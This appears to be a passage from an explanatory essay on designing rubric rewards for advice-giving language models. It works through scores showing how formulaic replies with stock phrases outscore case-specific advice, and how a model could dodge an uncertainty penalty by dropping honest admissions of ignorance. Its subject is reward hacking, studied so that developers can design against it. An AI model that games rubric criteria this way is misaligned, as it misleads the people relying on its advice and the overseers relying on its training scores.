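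The method could also be applied to letters asking for advice. One version of a letter could put the spare room on the second floor and another could put it on the ground floor. A model that always recommended the spare room would lose points for fit only in the second-floor version, but its stock phrases would earn credit in both. The developer would also need criteria for markers that depend on the letter, such as naming a specific fact that the letter leaves out.

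### A penalty for idle uncertainty

A developer could also penalize the fault directly. Take the second-floor spare room again, with its five criteria worth 2 points each, and add a penalty of weight W for replies whose stated uncertainty plays no part in the advice. The formulaic reply earns 8 points and has the fault. Each sensible, case-specific reply earns 4 points and gets W more for avoiding it. By the reward formula that Mahmoud and colleagues use, the scores are

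formulaic: 8 / (10 + W)

case-specific: (4 + W) / (10 + W)

The last column below is for a formulaic reply that leaves out "I can't know everything" and keeps the other three stock phrases.

| Penalty weight W | Formulaic | Case-specific | Formulaic, without the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 |

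Like the earlier penalty for advice that the letter rules out, this penalty makes the case-specific replies score higher than the original formulaic one only when its weight exceeds 4. At a weight of 6, the formulaic reply's GRPO advantage changes from +1.73 to −1.73. But a model can avoid the penalty and earn 0.75 by leaving out the admission of uncertainty and keeping the other phrases. The penalty would then teach the model to stop admitting ignorance without improving its advice.

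A developer might catch this kind of loophole before training. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes replies that meet every criterion of a rubric but do the task badly. If an independent judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric so that the bad reply loses credit. This repeats for up to seven rounds. Models trained with the resulting rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The method depends on the judge recognizing the defect, and a false claim is probably easier to recognize than a sentence that has no effect on the advice.

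One fix is to extend the penalty to any stated consideration that does not affect the advice. At a weight of 6, the formulaic reply then scores 0.5 with all four stock phrases and 0.375 with none, while the case-specific replies still score 0.625. A sensible reply that added stock phrases for the three criteria it missed would also score 0.625, so the weight has to be higher than 6 to discourage padding.

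All of this works only if the judge can detect the fault. If it misses the fault in a fraction q of formulaic replies and wrongly finds it in a fraction a of case-specific ones, their average scores at a weight of 6 are 0.5 + 0.375q and 0.625 − 0.375a, respectively. The case-specific replies therefore score higher on average only when q + a is below one third.

The judges in Fan and Yoon's deletion test fell far short of that standard, giving credit for missing content in about 70 to 82 percent of cases. Noticing that content is missing is probably easier than noticing that a sentence has no effect. A stronger judge would do better. In Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5 wrongly gave credit in only about 4 percent of its decisions. But most of the criteria in that comparison concerned what an answer contained, which a judge can often check by reading the answer once.

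A single reply may not show whether a consideration affected the advice. A developer could build the changed-fact test into the reward, giving credit for the sentence about the brother only if the advice changed appropriately when his reason changed. Training would also need irrelevant edits, so that the model didn't learn to change its advice after every edit. This would require at least twice as many replies. The developer would also have to test the trained model on other kinds of facts, because it might have learned to respond only to brothers' reasons.
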